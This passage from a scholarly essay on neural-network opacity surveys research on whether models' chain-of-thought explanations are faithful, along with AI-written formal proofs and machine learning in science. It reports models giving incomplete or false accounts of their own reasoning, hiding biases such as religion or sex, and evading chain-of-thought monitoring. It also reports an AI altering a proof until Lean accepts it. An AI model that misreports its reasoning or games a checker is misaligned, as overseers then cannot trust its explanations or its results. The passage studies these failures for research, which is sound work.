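In the most common test of a model's stated reasoning, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint.

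In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on new questions, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the order of the options. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models that write long chains of thought. When hints in the prompt changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged them about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

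More recent models do better on this test, though not consistently. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 questions to 12 models whose weights anyone may download, with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to their size. It also depended on the hint:

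| What the hint said | Share of reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| A data label listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young's possible explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that the model had changed, and that he counted acknowledgements more generously. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

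Users who read only the final answer may learn less about what changed it than they would from the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used cues closer to those a model might encounter in practice. For example, they asked models about a county's vote on resettling refugees and included information suggesting that the user was liberal or conservative. Sometimes the user's message summarized this information plainly. At other times the model had to infer the user's politics from emails or browsing history, or received the information from a software tool.

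Gema and colleagues counted only reasoning that stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's views, a stricter standard than a mere mention. All 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights, met this standard less often when they had to infer the user's preference than when it was stated. They also met it less often when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the tool and the message. This suggests that tests with a blunt hint in the question make stated reasoning look more complete than it is in ordinary use.

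### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint tests don't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from an incomplete one. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, and leaving out the hint doesn't show that the rest is false.

They support this with two experiments on small models. In the first, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. In the second, the models answered the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below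 50%, and for hints hidden in labels or symbols, further attempts made little difference.

The first experiment is good evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer, but text can affect an answer without explaining it. The second shows that one of the models could often mention the professor, which is little help to a user who sees only one attempt. The objection also seems weaker when what the chain of thought leaves out decided the answer. If a judge ruled for a company because it had bribed her, a judgment that discussed only the contract might contain no false sentences, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of her ruling.

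Some explanations go further and supply a false cause. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Albert Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought giving a reason to leave him out. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in over 99% of the lists without an inserted reason and in 7% to 44% with one, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

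When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models' answers often cited unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover different fields. When the inserted reason was mild, for instance that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, the answers cited it between 14% and 71% of the time. When it was hatred of humans, the rate was between 1% and 18%. Because the reasons were planted, these rates may not apply to reasoning that a model produces by itself. The results still show that a sensible-sounding answer to "why?" is weak evidence about the cause, even when the cause is in the model's own text.

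### Whether the explanations help people predict

A stated reason usually implies something about other cases, and researchers can test this without planting anything misleading. If a model rejects a job candidate because she has no management experience, then adding some to her profile should improve her chances. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) reports that adding the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile raised how often models chose that candidate by only about 2 percentage points more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The stated reason was rarely the deciding one, though it may have been one of several, in which case supplying the missing qualification might not be enough.

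Other results are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judged explanations by whether they helped an observer predict what a model would do next. They gave 18 models cases such as a patient who might have heart disease, and recorded each model's answer and explanation. Other language models then had to predict its answer for a real case that differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score was

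(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

To check whether any sensible explanation would have helped, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. So another model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, and the remainder suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

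Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all the predicting models. A method that is useful on average can therefore be badly wrong about the case a patient asks about, and the wording of the explanation may not reveal the error.

### Short explanations and faithful ones

Søgaard thinks that anyone who explains a network has to trade brevity against faithfulness. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out most of the story, and a half-page summary leaves out more. He treats explanation as a search for a simpler stand-in for the network, one that minimises

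difference from the network + λ · size of the stand-in

where λ determines how much brevity counts. Engineers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000, far too many for anyone to take in.

Suppose a loan program adds up 401 quantities and approves an application if the total is at least 5. For one applicant, the first quantity contributes 6 points and each of the others contributes 0.01, so the total is 10. An explanation that names only the first quantity accounts for 60% of the total, while one that accounts for 90% has to name 301 quantities.

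But the applicant may only want to know why the bank approved the loan. Without the first quantity her total would have been 4, and without the other 400 it would still have been 6. A single sentence about the first quantity can therefore answer her question faithfully. If the bank had required 9.995 points, removing any one of the 401 quantities would have led to a refusal, so no short list could include every quantity needed for approval.

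So the trade-off between accuracy and brevity usually depends on the question, and people can often overcome it by reading a longer explanation. They can't when a question has no accurate answer short enough for a person to understand. This is probably the case for some outputs of large networks, because they depend on thousands of small, unrelated influences. But nothing in Søgaard's argument implies that it is the case for all of them, and the outputs of the network of 467 billion copies are easy to explain.

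### The doctor and the eyebrows

Søgaard also asks what people are comparing networks with when they call them opaque. He returns to the doctor whose sleep apnoea patients all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and names her Mary. Eric, a patient who also has bushy eyebrows, describes his symptoms, and Mary diagnoses sleep apnoea. Eric noticed her looking at his eyebrows, suspects they influenced her, and complains to the health authorities.

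The authorities probably could not find out. Mary may not know herself, and psychologists have found that people's reports of their own motives are often wrong. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice. The language models' explanations in Turpin and colleagues' study also left out the position of an option.

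A network would be easier to investigate than Mary. Engineers could give it Eric's record again with thinner eyebrows and see whether the diagnosis changed, but nobody can make Mary forget Eric and meet him again. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on language models that assessed loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It never gave religion as a reason. Instead, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as acceptable in one application and as a serious problem in the other.

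Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Some of those changes were probably due to chance rather than religion, since a borderline application can get different answers on different attempts. The test is therefore better evidence of an overall bias than of why the model made any one decision. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It found that patients' sex had influenced at least 19% of a model's correct thyroid diagnoses, almost always without being mentioned, but could not identify which ones.

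Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people. That seems right when testing for a suspected influence. It is less clear in general, because people know a lot about the mistakes other people tend to make, and would think to check whether a doctor was tired or prejudiced. With a network, they may not know what to suspect. The comparison also doesn't rule out that both Mary and the network are opaque.

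Some people reply that doctors, unlike networks, can be held to the reasons they give. If Mary says she diagnosed Eric with sleep apnoea because he stops breathing at night, he can ask for a test, and her colleagues can object if she ignores the same symptom in the next patient. She is committed to that reason even if it isn't an accurate report of what led her to the diagnosis, and she can lose her licence if she doesn't act consistently with it.

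This difference is important, but it concerns responsibility more than explanation. Eric can check whether he stops breathing at night no matter who suggested the diagnosis, and he can hold the hospital responsible for using a network. People can also test whether a language model's stated reasons are consistent across cases. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve.

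A person confronted with this might be embarrassed and decide more carefully next time. Criticising a model in one conversation normally doesn't change its weights, so the next user will get the same behaviour until engineers correct it. That may be a good reason to leave some decisions to people, but it doesn't show that Mary's explanation of her diagnosis is more faithful than a network's.

### The three readings applied to one answer

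These difficulties support the process reading more than any other. For many outputs of large networks, nobody can currently give an account that is faithful, reasonably complete and short enough to understand, and models' own explanations are no substitute. But the reading is too strong if it covers every question about an output. Researchers can show that a model's stated reasoning left out the cause of an answer only when they already know something about that cause. In the hint tests, they know the hint probably changed the answer because they can compare it with the answer the model gave without the hint.

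The failures of heat maps, influence estimates and stated reasons give little support to the in-principle reading. They are faults of particular methods, and researchers found many of them by using better methods. A stronger argument would identify an output that people want to explain and prove that no account of it that humans could grasp would be faithful. The most likely candidates are outputs with thousands of unrelated causes, though even then people could know any one of the causes.

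The sum of 36 and 59 illustrates the results reading. The model described its method inaccurately but correctly answered 95, and a user with good evidence that the model adds two-digit numbers correctly could have known the answer was right without any explanation. The danger is in treating a fluent explanation as that evidence. A patient who believes a diagnosis because the reasons sound sensible may be relying on reasons the network never used.

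## Whether opaque networks have given people knowledge

Cases in which a network produced something nobody knew before are a better test of the results reading than a language model correctly adding 36 and 59, which contributes nothing to human knowledge. Several of the best cases come from mathematics, where philosophers were already arguing in the 1970s about whether people can know the result of a computation they cannot survey.

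### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases and checked them with a supercomputer, which took more than a month. No one has yet found a proof that a mathematician could check without a computer.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics an experimental science. In his view, belief in the theorem depends on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which people can learn only from experience. He still thought that mathematicians know the theorem, in the way a chemist knows the boiling point of a liquid, by trusting a piece of equipment.

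Tyler Burge later compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember proving a preliminary result that morning. She doesn't test her memory before using the result, or cite her memory as evidence in her paper. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster, and they could say at any point what it was doing. On this view their knowledge is a priori, which means its justification doesn't depend on experience.

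Tymoczko and Burge disagree about what kind of knowledge Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-color theorem gives people, but both think it gives them knowledge. If either is right, the argument from surveyability is wrong to deny that people can know the result of a computation no one can survey. This doesn't show whether people can gain knowledge from opaque neural networks, because Appel and Haken understood their program.

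In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey accept Burge's view but argue that it doesn't extend to networks. They imagine a mathematician who trains a network to recognise whether four colours are enough for a given graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The network has never made a mistake in tests, and it now labels all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases as colourable. (The real cases needed a more complicated check.) The mathematician has strong evidence for the theorem, but she can't regard the network as doing her reasoning for her, because she doesn't know what it is doing. Duede and Davey think her belief is justified by induction but isn't mathematical knowledge.

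The evidence would also be weaker than it sounds, since one wrong label could make her miss a counterexample. If the network passed 3,000 tests without a mistake, she could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000. But a network with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have an 84% chance of mislabeling at least one of 1,834 graphs.

She could do much better by training the network to output the colouring itself. A simple program could then confirm that no line joins two points of the same colour, and it wouldn't matter how the network had found the colouring.

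In 2023, researchers used a language model to search for large cap sets. A cap set, in this case, is a collection of lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The model wrote programs that build cap sets, and the researchers scored the results and gave earlier programs back to the model to improve. They eventually got a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest found before had 496. One can check it by going through all 130,816 pairs of lists, working out the only list that would complete a forbidden trio with each pair, and confirming that this list isn't in the collection.

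### What a proof checker checks

Other results need a proof, which may be too long for anyone to check. Duede and Davey suggest having the network write its proof in a formal language that an ordinary program can check. The program checks that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that every step follows by a permitted rule, such as inferring "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". People can understand this program as well as Appel and Haken understood theirs. If the program accepts the proof, they can know the theorem is true, even if nobody understands the network that wrote the proof.

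In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within a few hours of each other. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, explains that Leslie Valiant had made this conjecture in 1979. It concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

determinant = ad − bc

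permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of products that each contain one number from every row and every column. In the determinant, half of these products are subtracted. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 of these products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication, because the number of these operations it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

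Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP consists of 70 pages of text and 73,000 lines of code for a proof checker called Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). OpenAI's has 440,000 lines. Lean accepted Anthropic's proof before any mathematician had gone through it, so people could already know that VP ≠ VNP.

In December, Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that the counterexample, by Anthropic's model Claude, is only five pages long. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space, such as stretches and rotations. A line or plane through the origin is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, doubling the width of a picture leaves the horizontal line through its centre invariant, but a quarter turn leaves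 no line invariant.

Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space leaves some part of the space invariant, other than the origin alone and the whole space. (A bounded operator never lengthens anything by more than a fixed factor.) Claude constructed a bounded operator that leaves no such part invariant.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the proof and ran three separately written checkers on it, all of which accepted it. Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them, and Lean has had such a bug. The outsiders also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author could "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom.

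A proof checker doesn't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, but would accept a proof of a statement that was true but less interesting than the author thought. The auditors of the counterexample therefore checked that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class.

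Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Xena mentions a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups whose definitions alone take about 5,600 lines. In a collection of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

A written proof may also differ from its formal version. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI paper on the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. The check then supports the theorem stated in the code but not the argument in the paper.

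None of these problems comes from the network's opacity. To check whether a formal statement is the right one, a mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions, and understanding Claude's weights would not help.

A defender of the results reading can say, as with the factors of 8,051, that the knowledge came from the check and not from the network. This is correct, and Duede and Davey agree that people gain such knowledge only indirectly. But the results reading then rules out much less in mathematics, because it applies only to outputs that come without a proof, and a mathematician would also be cautious about an unproved claim from a human colleague.

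### Discovery and justification

Outside mathematics, nobody can confirm a claim just by examining a proof. An earthquake forecast may follow correctly from its assumptions and still be wrong. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity often doesn't matter, because scientists use networks to find hypotheses and then justify them by other means. Philosophers have distinguished discovery from justification since Hans Reichenbach's work in the 1930s. For example, a chemist might get an idea from a dream, but her experiments have to support it.

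One of Duede's two cases is about knots, which mathematicians can describe by geometric or algebraic properties. Researchers suspected that the two kinds of property were related, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, when guessing would have succeeded about 25% of the time. They then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error, and found three that mattered most. From these they defined a new quantity, the slope, and made a conjecture. Some specially constructed knots violated it, so they revised it and proved that

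|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

where c is a constant, and the volume and injectivity radius are further geometric properties. The proof doesn't mention the network.

Duede's other case concerns where aftershocks follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the best existing theory ranked them correctly about 58% of the time, and a network did so 85% of the time. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these three relevant. Duede argues that whether the improved theory is justified depends on its own fit with physics and observation, so it doesn't matter whether the network represents any of those quantities internally.

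Duede is right that the final results didn't depend on trusting a network, but the networks did justify some beliefs along the way. Before anyone had a theorem relating the geometric and algebraic properties of knots, the network's 78% success rate was good evidence that these properties were connected. The researchers got this evidence by comparing the network's outputs with known signatures, without needing to understand its hidden layers.

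Duede is stricter about outputs that scientists treat as findings in their own right. He thinks success on held-out cases usually doesn't meet a discipline's standards, and that scientists would then need to understand the network's reasoning. This seems too strict for some disciplines. Medical researchers accept treatments based on randomised trials even when nobody knows how the treatments work, and the Swedish mammography trial tested a network by the same standard.

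### Asteroids and black holes

Doboszewski and Elder look at astronomy, where researchers can rarely run experiments. In one project, 11,482 volunteers searched images from the Hubble Space Telescope and identified 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers trained a network on these trails and used it to search the full archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. A flag was therefore a reason to look at an image, but not enough to establish that an asteroid was there. The confirmed trails were new knowledge that people might never have gained without the network.

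Images of black holes are harder to check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but they record so little of the incoming signal that many different images fit the data. Its team therefore used several methods to reconstruct each image and trusted only the features that were consistent across them. The methods produced a ring but put the bright spots along it in different positions. None of the team's official images had involved machine learning by July 2026, but networks could speed up the work, which is slow. The image from the 2018 observations did not appear until 2024.

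Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

- Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
- They test it in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- In a new domain, its results agree with those of independent methods.

They think the first three conditions are enough for monitoring a black hole that astronomers have already imaged, and that new domains also require the fourth. None of the conditions requires anyone to explain the network.

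A network can add evidence even if scientists can trust it only when other methods agree, because agreement between methods can be stronger evidence than the result of any one of them. Suppose that astronomers consider a ring as likely as not, and that each of two methods shows a ring 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. If one method shows a ring, the probability that it is real is 90%. If two independent methods show one, the probability is about 99%. If the methods share the same bias and always agree, the probability stays at 90%.

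Independent confirmation is difficult to get. PRIMO, a machine-learning method that isn't a deep network, produced a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 after training on 30,720 snapshots from simulations. Its settings also relied on an earlier estimate of the black hole's mass, based partly on the same observations, so its agreement with the earlier image is weaker evidence than it seems. Doboszewski and Elder advise against trusting details finer than the telescope can resolve.

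They are more worried about the simulations. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, no simulation matched all 11 facts the team had drawn from observations, and researchers can't tell which assumptions caused the mismatch. A method trained on these simulations could inherit their errors, so scientists could understand every weight in it and still be wrong about the black hole.

### The shapes of proteins

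Duede mentions protein structure prediction as a case where opacity prevents scientists from evaluating the reasons for a result. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence.

Scientists have tested programs that predict protein shapes in a competition whose organisers have unpublished measurements of those shapes. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for most of the proteins. It also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, and researchers can check these estimates against measured structures.

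Protein structure prediction is one of the strongest counterexamples to the results reading. Suppose a biologist looks up the predicted shape of a protein that nobody has measured. The protein resembles many whose shapes the program has predicted correctly, and the program gives a high confidence estimate for the part that interests her. Her reason to believe the prediction is much like the reason she would have to believe a reading from a well-tested instrument. If people can learn anything from instruments they don't understand, it is hard to see why she couldn't know the rough shape of that part.

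The prediction would probably have been different if the protein had a different shape, which is a reason not to compare her to the holder of the raffle ticket, as a sceptic might. She has more reason to doubt predictions for proteins unlike any in the tests, and for parts of a protein with low confidence estimates. In those cases, she may be better off treating the prediction as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

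### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

The biologist may know what shape a protein has without understanding why it folds that way. This can happen even with a mathematical proof. Lean (2026) recounts that the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and that Johan Commelin led a team that verified it in the proof assistant Lean. The team also simplified the proof, without fully understanding it.

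Unlike a protein prediction, a proof contains an argument, and people can often learn why the result is true by studying it. A day after Anthropic released its proof of VP ≠ VNP, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained its strategy in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof splits the problem into two cases and uses a different, already familiar technique for each. Mathematicians can learn from it without knowing how the model thought of it.

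Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to this kind of understanding is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it represents. Her example of a simple model is Thomas Schelling's account of segregation. Two kinds of counter occupy a board, and a counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, even though no counter needs most of its neighbours to be of its own kind.

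Everyone can understand Schelling's model, but by itself it shows only how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers need evidence that people there move for the reason the model assumes. They don't need to know the order in which the counters moved or the programming language the model was written in. Sullivan concludes that people can learn from a model without knowing many of its details, and that a fully transparent model may explain nothing.

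Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of about 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 medical conditions. It was more accurate than competing models, but one of its makers said of such models that "we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks the network can explain how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. It can't explain why a particular patient develops schizophrenia, which she attributes mainly to a lack of evidence about how the patterns in the records relate to the causes of the disease.

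Sullivan is right that reading every weight in Deep Patient wouldn't reveal what causes schizophrenia. But opacity makes link uncertainty harder to reduce. Researchers could test Schelling's explanation because they knew it was about people's preferences. If nobody knows which patterns a network relies on, it is hard to know what evidence to collect. Sullivan suggests that methods such as heat maps give modellers a good enough idea of those patterns, but some of those maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

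Beisbart sets out more exactly what understanding requires in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*. Someone who understands why an event happened must meet five conditions:

- She has an explanation, which is an argument that leads to the event, includes something like a law or a cause, and leaves out irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in central respects.
- She accepts it.
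- She can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.
- She has good reason to accept it.

Suppose a network trained on past weather predicts a thunderstorm. Its user may know that a storm is coming, but the prediction doesn't explain why. The network's weights may contain an explanation, but scientists typically don't know whether they do, so they can't accept it or reason with it. Even if the explanation existed, only the correctness condition would be met. Susan, who checked every step of a simulation, would have the same difficulty if she couldn't turn the steps into an explanation.

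Beisbart and Sullivan disagree less than they seem to. Beisbart asks whether a person understands an event just because a network predicted it, and he accepts that scientists can use networks in a longer investigation that leads to understanding. In the work on aftershocks, for example, the network's predictions didn't explain anything, but they led researchers to physical quantities from which they could build an explanation.

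For practical purposes, people sometimes need to know only how to do something, not why it works. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured scurvy, almost two centuries before chemists identified vitamin C. Sailors who carried lemon juice knew how to prevent the disease. A network that recommends effective treatments could give doctors similar know-how.

The lack of a rationale mattered when conditions changed. In the nineteenth century the British navy replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on an Arctic expedition in 1875. Nobody had known which property of the fruit prevented the disease. Doctors who follow a network without a rationale run the same risk when a hospital changes its equipment or its patients. They can reduce the risk if they keep testing the network, but they may learn about a problem only after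 it has harmed someone.

### Keeping control of research

Humphreys has a more general worry, that people are losing their place at the centre of science. Ratti describes it as a worry about epistemic control, which consists of tracking and tracing. Scientists track a method if they can establish that what it does meets the standards of their field. They trace it if at least some of them can explain in the terms of their field how it reached its result.

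Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, because the control that scientists need depends on their goal. Cancer researchers who want to explain a tumour need to know how its genes and molecules interact, and they can't usefully match a large network's internal quantities to these. But researchers who only want to sort tumours into types can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. They can track its results well enough for sorting, even though they can't say how it produced them.

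People also make many of the decisions that shape a network, such as which data to use, how to measure success, and whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. These choices give scientists some control, but they don't make the hidden layers easier to understand. An engineer who has carefully chosen a network's data may still be surprised by what it learns from them.

Ratti raises a different worry about control, that the tools may change what scientists try to do. Networks are good at prediction and classification, so biologists who use them may give up looking for mechanisms. A field could then learn a great deal about which tumours respond to which drugs but little about why. Ratti adds that every scientific method probably influences research in this way. Opacity doesn't force biologists to abandon explanation, but if predictions are easier to get than explanations,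 they may need to set aside money and time for explanations.
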